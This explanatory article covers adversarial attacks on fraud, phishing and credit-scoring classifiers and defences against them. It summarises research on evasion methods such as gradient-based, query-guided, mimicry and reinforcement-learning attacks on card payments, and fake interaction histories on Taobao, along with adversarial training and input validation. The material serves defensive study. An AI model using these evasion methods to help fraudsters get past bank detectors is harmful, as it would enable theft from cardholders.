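# Adversarial attacks on fraud detectors and other deployed classifiers, and defence by data sanitisation and response perturbation

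## How a fraud classifier works and who attacks it

A fraud classifier is a statistical model that uses records of past payments to estimate how likely a new payment is to be fraudulent. Banks and payment firms use these models to decide which payments to approve. Fraudulent payments on cards issued in the European Economic Area totalled €1.3 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Mail providers and security companies use similar classifiers to detect spam, phishing pages and malicious programs. Attackers try to make all of these classifiers fail. For example, a fraudster whose payment the bank declines can change something and try again. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of ways to resist them.

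### One payment through the system

Suppose someone tries to buy a €400 phone online with a stolen card number. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, describes five layers of control for such a payment. The first is a set of routine checks that establish within milliseconds whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit cover the amount, and how many attempts the user has made. The second consists of blocking rules, if-then statements that the bank's investigators write by hand. One such rule denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the details of the current payment, not the card's history. They have to be right nearly every time because any payment that triggers one is blocked.

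A payment that passes both layers is still little more than an amount, a time, a card and a shop. These raw features don't show whether a payment is unusual for the customer, since €400 for a phone is ordinary for one person and unheard of for another. The system therefore computes aggregated features from the history of the card and of the shop. Those in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* include how many payments the customer made over the past one, seven and thirty days, how much the customer spent on average, and what share of recent payments at the same terminal turned out to be fraudulent. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) added 13 aggregated features to the raw features of more than 30 million real card payments. The performance of a random forest (a model that combines many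 decision trees) rose by about a third, from 0.163 to 0.219, still far below the 1 that a perfect detector would score.

The trained model turns these features into a score, usually a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. Investigators also write scoring rules by hand, such as one that assigns 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. Unlike these rules, which cover patterns that someone has already noticed, the model can combine many features at once and pick up patterns that nobody wrote down.

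The bank turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* gives an example of ten payments, two of which are fraudulent and score 0.9 and 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 catches the first fraud, misses the second and blocks no genuine payments. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both frauds but also blocks two genuine payments, which scored 0.45 and 0.4. No threshold classifies all ten payments correctly, and no threshold in a real system avoids every error either.

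Systems differ in when they score a payment. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's design, scoring happens after the payment has gone through, so a high score can lead the bank to block the card but cannot stop the €400 payment. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that runs a quick check while the payment is pending, which must finish within about a hundred milliseconds, and a slower analysis afterwards that uses the card's history.

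At the end of the process, investigators look at the few most suspicious payments each day, phone the cardholders and label each payment genuine or fraudulent. The labels for nearly all other payments come from customers. The usual sign of fraud in online shopping is a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the card's bank returns the money. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) attributes the delay in reporting to the time people need to notice that someone else is using their card. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the operators had blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days, and cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check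 their statements, and that a fraud nobody reports stays in the data as a genuine payment.

The delay affects the features as well as the labels. A bank cannot yet know this week's fraud rate at a shop, so the Handbook's terminal feature leaves out the latest seven days and uses the period before them. Suppose a shop took 300 payments in that earlier period, 3 of them fraudulent, and 100 in the past week, 6 of them fraudulent. The feature is then 1%, while the current rate is 6%. Fraudsters who move quickly from shop to shop benefit from this gap even if they don't know about it.

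Finally, the bank retrains the model on the new labels. It has little choice, because the system must keep up with customers' changing habits, as Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023). But retraining also adds a fraudster's own payments to the next training set, some of them under the wrong label.

### An invented bank

This and later examples use an invented bank that handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier checks payments while they are pending, catches 80% of the fraud and declines 0.5% of genuine payments.

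| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 6,590 | 993,410 | 1,000,000 |

The 4,990 genuine payments in the blocked column are false declines. The classifier blocks only one genuine payment in two hundred, but genuine payments are so much more common than fraudulent ones that false declines outnumber blocked frauds by about three to one. About 24% of the 6,590 blocked payments are fraudulent, which is the classifier's precision. Its recall, the share of all frauds that it blocks, is 80%.

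Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here because it ranks the bank's classifier below one that approves everything. The bank's classifier makes 5,390 mistakes, so it is 99.46% accurate. One that approves everything stops no fraud, but it makes only 2,000 mistakes, so it is 99.8% accurate.

The bank needs to weigh the cost of each kind of mistake. Compared with approving everything, the classifier prevents 1,600 frauds but causes 4,990 false declines, so it saves the bank money if a missed fraud costs more than about 3.1 times as much as a false decline. It usually does, because the bank often has to refund the stolen amount and a fraudster who gets one payment through tends to try for more. However, the Fraud Detection Handbook notes that there is no agreed way to measure the cost of either mistake, and a customer whose card is declined at the wrong moment may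 lose far more than the price of a telephone call.

The bank's fraud rate of 0.2% gives round numbers but is high. The EBA and ECB report that, by number, 0.016% and 0.014% of card payments were fraudulent in the first and second halves of 2024. Those figures probably leave out attempts that banks stopped, so a classifier would see a somewhat higher rate. At roughly the reported rate, 150 frauds per million payments, the same classifier would block 120 frauds and 4,999 genuine payments, so only about 2% of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. When fraud is rarer, a defence that adds even slightly to false declines blocks more genuine payments for each fraud it stops.

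### Attackers by goal, knowledge and capability

Whether a classifier can be fooled depends on who is attacking it. Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also classifies attacks by whether they occur while the model trains or after the bank has deployed it.

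They sort goals by what the attack damages. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the answer the attacker wants, which in fraud detection nearly always means approving a fraudulent payment. At the invented bank, such attacks would raise the number of approved frauds above 400. An attack on availability makes the system unusable for everyone else, and here it would raise the number of honest payments declined above 4,990. If an attacker doubled the rate of false declines to 1%, the bank would turn away 9,980 honest payments, and the precision of its blocks would fall from 24% to 14%. At some point the bank would have to loosen the classifier or turn it off. Attacks on privacy extract information about the people in the training data or about the model itself, without changing the model's decisions.

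An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Card fraudsters fall in between. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that fraudsters may know how the system builds its features and what general type of model it uses, but not the model's weights, which change with every retraining, or the aggregated features of a particular stolen card.

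The fraudster chooses the amount of the payment and can often choose the time and the shop, but cannot alter the card's fixed properties and can seldom influence its history. Because investigators see so few payments, a fraudulent one does not have to look legitimate to a person, as a doctored image does. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, which concern the training data, its labels, the model, its source code, the inputs at prediction time, and query access (the ability to submit inputs and receive answers). The main attacks require different capabilities.

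| Attack | Stage | What it damages | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input at prediction time so that the classifier gets it wrong | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input; query access helps |
| Poisoning: altering or adding training data so that the classifier learns something the attacker wants | Training | Availability if the whole model gets worse, integrity if only chosen inputs slip through | Control of some training records, sometimes of their labels |
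| Backdoor: poisoning that makes the model err only on inputs with a chosen feature pattern, the trigger | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control of some training records and of later inputs |
| Model extraction: building a copy of the model from its answers to chosen queries | Deployment | Privacy of the model | Query access |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a given record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy of the people in the data | Query access |

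One of these attacks can make another easier. A copy of the bank's model is useful to a fraudster mainly as a surrogate model, where they can test ways to evade detection without risking a card.

An attacker learns more from a query that returns a score than from one that returns only a decision. With score access, a fraudster who lowers the price of the phone and sees the score drop from 0.71 to 0.64 knows that the change helped, even though the bank would still decline the payment. With decision-only access, the fraudster sees "declined" both times and learns something only when a change carries the payment across the threshold. Customers at a checkout normally have decision-only access, and payment firms work to keep it that way. Stripe, a large payment processor, tells merchants to present a decline for suspected fraud exactly as they would a generic one, and to do the same for cards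 reported stolen. Merchants see more than customers do. In a sample response in Stripe's *Declines*, the merchant's software receives a reason for the decline and a coarse risk level, in this case "normal". A fraudster who runs a shop, or has broken into a shop's systems, may therefore learn more than one who has only a customer's access.

A fraudster whose card payment is approved cannot tell at once whether the attempt has succeeded, because an investigator may examine the payment afterwards and block the card (Lunghi et al., 2023).

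Most of these ideas began in research on spam filters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues and, separately, Lowd and Meek showed in 2004 that senders could alter messages to get past the simple linear classifiers in these filters. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter by filling training messages labelled as spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, which made the filter block legitimate mail too. They also proposed one of the first methods for cleaning training data. Researchers did not find comparable weaknesses in the neural networks that classify images until 2013, and most research since then has concerned images.

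### Three defences, and how to test them

Data sanitisation removes suspicious records from the training set before training, to stop poisoning. Input cleaning checks, clips or simplifies an input before the model scores it, to stop evasion. Response perturbation alters the model's answers, for example by rounding them, withholding them or adding noise, to stop model extraction, membership inference and evasion attacks that repeatedly query the model to refine an input.

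Any of the three can easily look good when tested on past fraud. Suppose the invented bank adds a check that stops every payment above three times the cardholder's average, and tries it on last month's 400 missed frauds. If 300 of them were above that limit, the check appears to stop three quarters of the missed fraud. But those 300 came from people who had no reason to avoid large purchases. Once the check is in force, a fraudster who knows or guesses that it exists can buy several cheap things instead of one phone. The check then still declines legitimate payments, but the bank doesn't get the benefit it measured. A fair test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of that defence.

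Defences that skipped this test have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of those defences protected image models, whose attackers have freedoms that a card thief lacks, so the results do not transfer fully to fraud detection. They do show that stopping attacks designed without knowledge of a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use also currently lack security proofs of the kind that cryptographers rely on, and most defences are supported only by experiments.

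Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a test should grant the attacker. The traditional approach in computer security is to assume the attacker knows everything, because any secret may leak and a defence should not depend on one. Lunghi and colleagues accept this principle, known as "no security through obscurity", but doubt that it fits card fraud. A skilful attacker might talk an employee into revealing the model or plant malware to read a victim's payment history, but such efforts are hard to repeat across thousands of cards, and a fraud that does not scale is a limited threat to a bank. In their earlier paper, they also warn that if a bank overestimates the danger, its defences will continuously reduce accuracy. At the invented bank, a defence that raised the rate of false declines from 0.5% to 0.6% would turn away another 998 honest payments in every million, even when no one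 was attacking.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate an attacker's knowledge of the defence from their control over the payment. Knowledge of the defence is easier to acquire. Many methods are public, a single insider can leak the details, and a fraudster with a supply of stolen cards can infer a good deal from which payments fail. A serious test should therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence. But a test that lets the attacker rewrite a card's thirty-day history at will measures a threat that few banks face.

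## Evasion: altering a fraudulent payment until it is approved

Evasion is the most direct attack on a fraud classifier. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, points out that evasion, unlike poisoning, leaves the training data and the model unchanged. A thief who wants to buy a €400 phone with a stolen card can try a cheaper phone, another shop or another time of day, and needs only one combination that the bank approves.

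### What counts as evasion

Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a payment into those the attacker controls, such as the amount (x_c), those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the card number (x_k), and those the attacker neither knows nor controls, such as the card's past payments (x_u). The bank's system f returns 0 if it approves the payment and 1 if it blocks it. Evasion is then a search for a value of x_c that gives

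f(x_c, x_k, x_u) = 0.

A usable definition also requires the altered payment to be valid, meaning that a customer could really submit it, and still profitable for the thief. Without the profit requirement, evasion would be trivial, since they could nearly always get a €1 payment approved.

Because x_u is hidden, the thief cannot know in advance which payments will be approved, and can only weigh the chance of approval against the gain. Suppose the €400 phone has a 20% chance of approval, a €150 pair of headphones 70%, and a €10 voucher 95%. The expected gains are €80, €105 and €9.50, so the thief should buy the headphones.

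In evasion, a thief changes a payment because the classifier would have blocked the original version. Fraud also changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If thieves switch to a new games console because it resells well, and the model misses the new pattern, that is ordinary drift. Other fraud was never detectable. Many of the 400 frauds that the invented bank approves may look like genuine purchases even though nobody tried to disguise them.

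Under this definition, a thief who buys €50 items because they are easy to resell is not evading the detector. A thief who tries to buy the phone, is declined and then buys eight €50 items is evading it. So is a thief who has never heard of machine learning but has learned from other criminals that small purchases go through. The approved payments may be identical in all three cases, so a bank cannot measure evasion by counting the frauds it missed and has to look for declined attempts that came before them. The smaller purchases may also fail, because eight payments in a day raise the card's payment count, which is one of the aggregated features.

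### Four ways to search

Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes will help. The gradient of a score describes how much the score would move if each feature changed slightly. Take a simple model that adds up points and converts the total into a probability, so that 0.9 points give the phone a score of 0.71. If a night-time purchase adds 0.6 points and every €100 adds 0.2, an attacker who knows these weights can buy a €240 phone in the afternoon instead. The total falls to −0.02 and the score to just under 0.5. The best-known method of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

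x* = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where J is the model's error on the input x and ∇J is the gradient of that error. The attacker needs the model's weights and the value of every feature, and the model must have a usable gradient, as neural networks and logistic regression do.

Query-guided search uses trial and error instead of the model's weights. An attacker who sees scores can make random changes and keep those that lower the score, though a bank can hinder this by adding noise to the scores. An attacker who sees only decisions can use a method such as the Boundary Attack, which was designed for images. It starts from an input that already passes and moves it towards the one the attacker wants, checking at each step that it still passes. These methods require no knowledge of the model, but they do require many queries with nearly identical inputs.

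A third route, called transfer, is to find payments that fool a surrogate model and submit them to the target, hoping it makes the same mistakes. To build the surrogate, the attacker needs either payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, or access to the target's answers. Lunghi and colleagues describe earlier attacks of this kind on BankSealer, a banking fraud detector, in which the training data could be old or come from another bank. Those attacks also relied on malware on the victim's device to read past payments.

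Mimicry needs the least data. The attacker studies genuine payments and makes fraudulent ones that resemble them. The attacker does not need labels, because fraud is so rare that almost any leaked batch of payments is nearly all genuine.

### Why a card thief searches differently

Most of these methods come from research on images, where changes have to be too small for a person to notice. A thief can make large changes to a payment, so using an image attack that keeps changes small makes the thief's problem harder than it needs to be.

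In other respects a card thief is worse off than someone attacking an image classifier, who can usually query it many times before using the result. Each of the thief's queries is an attempted fraud, and a failed one may make the card unusable. Few thieves would use up 150 cards to get one phone, but Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave one score-based search 150 queries per input in tests on phishing and network-intrusion detectors. Another used 980 queries per input on the phishing data for every size of change they tested.

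The thief must also divide a limited supply of cards between trying new patterns and repeating ones that have worked, a problem known as the exploration-exploitation trade-off. A malware author can reuse a successful disguise against every computer running the same detector, but a thief's successful pattern may fail on the next card because that card has a different history, or stop working after the bank retrains its model.

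The hidden history hinders both gradient-based and query-guided attacks, because they assume that the attacker knows the starting input. Lunghi and colleagues cite evidence that most fraudsters don't seem to adapt their first fraud on a stolen card to the cardholder's past behaviour.

### FRAUD-RLA

Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA around these limits. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each round goes as follows:

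1. The program receives a new card and sees only its known features.
2. A small neural network turns these into a probability distribution over the features the attacker controls, including how they vary together, since a payment at a luxury shop, for example, usually has a high amount.
3. The program draws one payment from this distribution and submits it.
4. It receives a reward of 1 if the system approves the payment and 0 if not.
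5. A standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely.

The program explores by drawing payments at random, and the adjustments gradually make it draw more of the kinds that are approved. It starts with no data and never receives a score.

The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. Lunghi and colleagues trained them on three datasets. The first came from the Fraud Detection Handbook's payment simulator, whose features have known meanings, so the researchers could choose to hide the card's history or the shop's. The second was a public set of real European card payments from September 2013. Its publishers had replaced most of the features with mathematical combinations of them to protect customers,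 so the researchers picked at random which features to hide or fix. The third was artificial data unrelated to payments.

The mimicry attack used for comparison had a sample of genuine records, which FRAUD-RLA did not have. The table shows the average success rate of FRAUD-RLA over its first 300 and first 4,000 attempts, and that of the best version of mimicry.

| Data, and what the attacker does not control | Forest: FRAUD-RLA, 300 / 4,000 | Forest: mimicry | Network: FRAUD-RLA, 300 / 4,000 | Network: mimicry |
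|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, nothing | 15% / 75% | 86% | 72% / 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, shop history hidden | 12% / 53% | 57% | 64% / 91% | 60% |
| Simulated, card history hidden | 32% / 74% | 66% | 79% / 92% | 75% |
| Simulated, both hidden | 24% / 28% | 26% | 80% / 97% | 33% |
| Real, nothing | 87% / 91% | 99% | 87% / 93% | 94% |
| Real, 50% hidden | 76% / 89% | 71% | 88% / 95% | 41% |
| Real, 50% hidden and 25% known but fixed | 46% / 64% | 34% | 88% / 96% | 26% |

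In the fourth row, the attacker can neither see nor set either history, which is the closest case to an ordinary card thief. FRAUD-RLA gets 97% of its payments past the neural network but only 28% past the random forest, although the two models are about equally good at catching ordinary fraud. The 28% overstates what the attack adds, because the forest already missed 18% of the ordinary frauds in the test data.

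The attack does slightly better against the neural network when it controls fewer features. One likely reason is that it has less to learn and fewer chances to trigger the rule against extreme values.

Mimicry did better than FRAUD-RLA where the attacker controlled every feature, particularly when fraud and genuine payments were easy to tell apart. In one artificial problem with 64 features, mimicry got past the forest every time, while FRAUD-RLA succeeded 53% of the time. Mimicry worked about as well when trained on 1,000 records as on the full data, so an attacker would need only a small leak. But it quickly becomes less effective as the attacker controls fewer features, because a payment with a typical amount still looks wrong on a card with an unusual history.

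The forest's resistance is not reliable either. With three quarters of the features hidden or fixed, FRAUD-RLA succeeded 3% and 7% of the time on the two easier artificial problems, but 61% of the time on the hardest, where the forest was only 74% accurate before the attack. It also reached 64% on the real payments.

The experiments favour the attacker in several ways. The classifier did not change during the attack, and the attacker could submit payments at any speed. Every approval counted as an immediate success, whereas a real bank may block the card afterwards. Four thousand attempts is also a lot, given that the invented bank has only 2,000 frauds in a million payments. Lunghi and colleagues say FRAUD-RLA is not ready to use against a real system, partly because it cannot yet handle categorical features such as the type of shop. The result against the neural network is still worrying,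 because 300 attempts were enough for an 80% success rate and an organised group could plausibly make that many.

### Tests that mislead on tree models

Fraud detectors often use random forests or boosted trees (many small decision trees trained one after another and added together), so it matters whether these models' apparent resistance is real. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, seem at first to show that it isn't. They trained a logistic regression on the same public card data and applied the fast gradient sign method to the frauds it had caught, which cut its recall from 92% to 56%. They then gave a random forest the 36 altered frauds that had fooled the regression, and it missed 34 (94%).

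This is a small sample, and both models had learned from the same data, which made them more likely to share weaknesses. The bigger problem is that the attack moved every feature by 2.2, whatever the feature measured. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the payment happened 2.2 seconds later and was 2.2 smaller, neither of which would matter. But the scrambled features also moved by 2.2 each, and their original values in this payment were mostly between −4 and 3. No thief can make those changes, because they would require altering unknown mixtures of the original features, possibly including the card's history. The study is good evidence that attacks can transfer to a forest when the attacker controls every feature. That agrees with the FRAUD-RLA results, where the forest also did badly in those conditions, and with earlier findings on tree ensembles that *Robust Ensemble of Selectively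 Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) reviews.

A test can also make a tree model look much harder to evade than it is. A decision tree sorts payments by a series of cut-offs, so its score changes in steps. If the nearest cut-off is €300, payments of €400 and €399 get the same score. When an attack estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to a payment, the score stays the same, so the estimate gives no direction and the attack moves more or less at random.

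Rajhans and Khawarev measured this on a phishing detector built with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. They averaged its accuracy over a range of attack strengths, up to a change of 0.3 standard deviations in each feature. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients, average accuracy was 0.98, the same as with no attack, and giving ZOO more queries did not help it on this data. Average accuracy fell to 0.36 under Square Attack, which tries larger random changes and keeps those that help, and to 0.65 under HopSkipJump, even though that attack sees only the detector's decisions. The random forest did better, with 0.79 under Square Attack, but on one of the network-intrusion datasets it did worse than XGBoost, at 0.18 against 0.30.

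*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in another boosted-tree program, CatBoost, trained to detect network intrusions. ZOO produced no successful examples. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack succeeded 100% of the time, but with records that could not exist. A field that should have contained a 0 or a 1 contained values as high as 247,739. When Silva and colleagues forced the results to be valid, HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 48% and the Boundary Attack's to 12%. An attack designed for tables of data, which kept its changes valid throughout, reached 85%.

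A robustness figure for a tree model therefore means little unless researchers name the attack and check that the altered records are possible. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, also treats robustness as dependent on the test protocol. Rajhans and Khawarev did not check whether their altered records were possible, so their 0.36 describes a weakness in the model, not the success rate a real phisher could expect.

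### The cheapest change that works

One way to keep an attack realistic is to give each change an effort score. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) did this for a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Each step towards legitimate scored 1 if a phisher could make the change within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, and 4 if it would take weeks, such as building up web traffic. The researchers then searched for the set of changes with the lowest total score that would get each detected phishing site past the classifier.

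In tests, logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees had accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%. The median cost of evasion was 2 for each of the four. Most of the changes involved just three low-cost features: where the page's links lead, its certificate, and where its forms send their data.

Allagan and colleagues explain this with a proposition. Let c be the lowest cost of any single change, and suppose that a share α of detected phishing sites can pass with one change at that cost. Then at least a share α of them have an evasion cost of c or less, whichever classifier is used. If α is a half or more, the median cost is at most c. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, and its importance depends on how large α is. In their data, about 31% of sites could pass at a cost of 1, and most of the others needed only slightly more.

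To increase the effort that evasion takes, a defender has to remove the easily changed features or make them harder to fake. Removing only some of them is not enough. Allagan and colleagues built a version with eight features, most of them slow to change, but left in the certificate, and nearly every successful evasion relied on changing it. The median effort stayed at 2. Between 17% and 19% of sites became impossible to disguise from the tree models, but only when the researchers also ruled out making the slow features fully legitimate. Using fewer features also lowered the best model's accuracy from 96.5% to 90.4%.

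The dataset is old and the prices are estimates, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current phishing. The argument still applies to card fraud, where the amount and time are easy to change but the card's history is hard to change. It may also explain why the choice of model made no difference for phishing but a large difference against FRAUD-RLA. In the simulated payments with both histories hidden, easy changes were often not enough to get past the forest, so the minimum effort needed to evade it was higher than for the neural network. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying whether a classifier can learn to rely mainly on features that attackers cannot see or set.

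Attackers can easily fake an account's history if they own the account. On Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, sellers pay for fake purchases that push their products up the rankings, and the fake buyers can create whatever history they like. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the neural network that Taobao was using to detect these purchases in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*. One group of the network's features counted how often a user had interacted with each product category over the past month, for example by adding an item to the shopping cart. Two thirds of the fraudulent transactions had no such interactions, compared with 4% of genuine ones.

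Guo and colleagues calculated which interactions a fake buyer should add. Adding 30 reduced the detector's average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) from 0.89 to 0.24. Adding 20 disguised 85% of the caught frauds that had started with no interactions and 54% of those that had started with some, even though the latter had an average of 377. The attack was plausible because criminals were already selling scripts that browsed unrelated items before making a fake purchase.

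### Adversarial training

The main alternative to cleaning inputs or altering responses is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers. In the usual notation, the defender looks for model weights w that solve

min_w E[ max_δ L_w(x + δ, y) ],

where L is the model's error on an input x with the true label y, δ is a change the attacker is able to make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. In practice the defender takes known frauds, alters them until they score as low as possible, adds the altered copies to the training data with the label "fraud", retrains, and repeats.

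Guo and colleagues did this for Taobao. Average precision stayed above 0.85 under every attack they tried, including some stronger than those used in training. On unaltered data it was 0.89, the same as before. Taobao adopted the method in November 2018. All the attacks worked by adding interactions, so the study does not establish how well the model would work against other kinds of disguise.

Card payments are more difficult, because changing one payment also changes the aggregated features. If €1,200 has been spent on a card in the past hour, including the current payment of €100, reducing that payment to €50 must also reduce the total to €1,150. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method, built for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, that updates the aggregated features after each change. It calculates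 simple totals exactly but estimates the effects of moving a payment in time, because they are slow to compute.

They also interviewed fraud experts to give each change a cost score, on a scale where making every change to the maximum scores 100. Disguising the network connection scored 3 and disguising the location 4. Changing the time of the payment scored up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. A thief with many cards can escape one card's bad history by switching to another.

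On real card payments, adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, an unprotected model did no better than guessing. When there was no attack, the protected model performed 4% to 7% worse than the unprotected one. If that loss were entirely in recall, the invented bank would let through 64 to 112 frauds on top of the existing 400.

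Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt. As a rough calculation, suppose the unprotected model loses 30% of its performance on adapted fraud and nothing on the rest, while the protected one loses 4% to 7% on everything. Protection then gives better overall performance once adapted fraud exceeds about 13% to 23% of the total. Few banks can know whether they are above that level, because evasion is hard to tell from other missed fraud.

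Taobao's defence reduced performance very little by comparison, probably because it had to withstand only a few dozen extra interactions, whereas Feedzai's model had to recognise fraud after changes to the amount, time, location and card. When a defender assumes that attackers can change more about a payment, a larger number of genuine payments look like possible disguised fraud.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) on nearly 400,000 loans, changing only details an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income. Models trained against one gradient-based attack resisted another about equally well, but were much less resistant to random corruption of the same details. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even results.

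They also measured how often a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one. The rate was about 90% on unaltered applications, but after adversarial training the neural network scored 95–96% on attacked ones. Manipulated applications should not be easier to judge than unaltered ones, so the model had probably learned to recognise traces of that particular attack, which a fraudster using a different method would not leave.

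Tree models have no gradient to follow, so adversarial examples for training them must come from another source. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their tree models on inputs altered by Square Attack. The XGBoost phishing detector's average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.37 to 0.76, with almost no loss on unaltered inputs. The random forest had been the more robust of the two, but its average accuracy fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72. Rajhans and Khawarev suspect that the training attack was too strong for a model that already resisted moderate attacks.

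## Cleaning inputs at prediction time

Unlike adversarial training, input cleaning tries to stop evasion without changing the model. It works on one live payment at a time, while the customer waits. Data sanitisation may use similar tests for odd records, but it applies them to the training set, where the bank can spend days comparing thousands of records.

### Three ways to clean a payment

The simplest method is to reject records that could not be real. Suppose a record describes a €400 payment but gives the card's total spending for the day, including that payment, as €300. The two figures cannot both be right, so the bank can reject the record without scoring it. These validity rules differ from the blocking rules that investigators write, which stop payments that are possible but suspicious.

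Clipping replaces an extreme value with a limit, often three standard deviations from the average in the training data. If payments average €60 with a standard deviation of €80, the upper limit is €300, and the model scores a €400 payment as if it were €300. This prevents an attacker from pushing a feature far outside the range the model was trained on.

Coarsening reduces the number of values a feature can take. If the bank rounds amounts to the nearest €50, a thief who finds the phone for €390 has to get the price below €375 to affect the score. The idea comes from image classification, where *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed using fewer shades of colour, on the theory that fine gradations add little useful information but give attackers more ways to alter an image.

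### Attacks that follow the rules

In *FraudBench*, researchers at the University of Sydney tested how much protection validity rules give. They used four public datasets.

| Data | Records | Fraud or default | Main validity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are scrambled |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One value per category, no negative amounts |
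| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment matches the loan, open accounts do not exceed total accounts |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One value per category, amounts and locations within range |

They used a tenth of each dataset to train a neural network, an XGBoost model, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two models and a logistic regression. They repeated this with three random seeds. The main attack followed the neural network's gradient for ten steps and could move each numerical feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations.

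They ran this attack under three protocols. The first allowed any record, even an impossible one. The second discarded those of the first's records that broke a rule, as a bank's validator would. The third built the rules into the attack, which repaired the record after every step. A stricter version of the third also left unchanged any feature that a real attacker could not change, such as a credit-bureau record.

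The loan data shows how the repair works. The monthly instalment I depends on the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

I = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A €10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of €332. If an attack lowers the loan to €9,000, the instalment must fall to €299. The unconstrained attack changes the two figures separately, so they almost never satisfy the instalment formula. The repaired attack recalculates the instalment each time.

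The next table gives the neural network's PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision). The number after the slash is the average count of valid records whose prediction changed.

| Data | No attack | Any record allowed | Invalid records removed | Rules built in | Rules built in, fixed features untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.306 / 3.7 | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.105 / 2,832.3 |
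| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 / 0.0 | 0.433 / 0.0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.412 / 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 / 0.0 | 0.626 / 0.0 | 0.440 / 17.0 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

A lender that tested its validator only on the unconstrained attack would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. On average, 3.7 successful records survive the validator, and PR-AUC returns almost to its normal level, because an attack that ignores the rules seldom produces a consistent loan application. An attacker who keeps the application's figures consistent succeeds on 2,832.3 records, from a test set of about 26,800, and lowers PR-AUC as much as the unconstrained attack does without the validator. Not all of these records are bad loans that the model would now approve, because the count includes predictions that changed in either direction.

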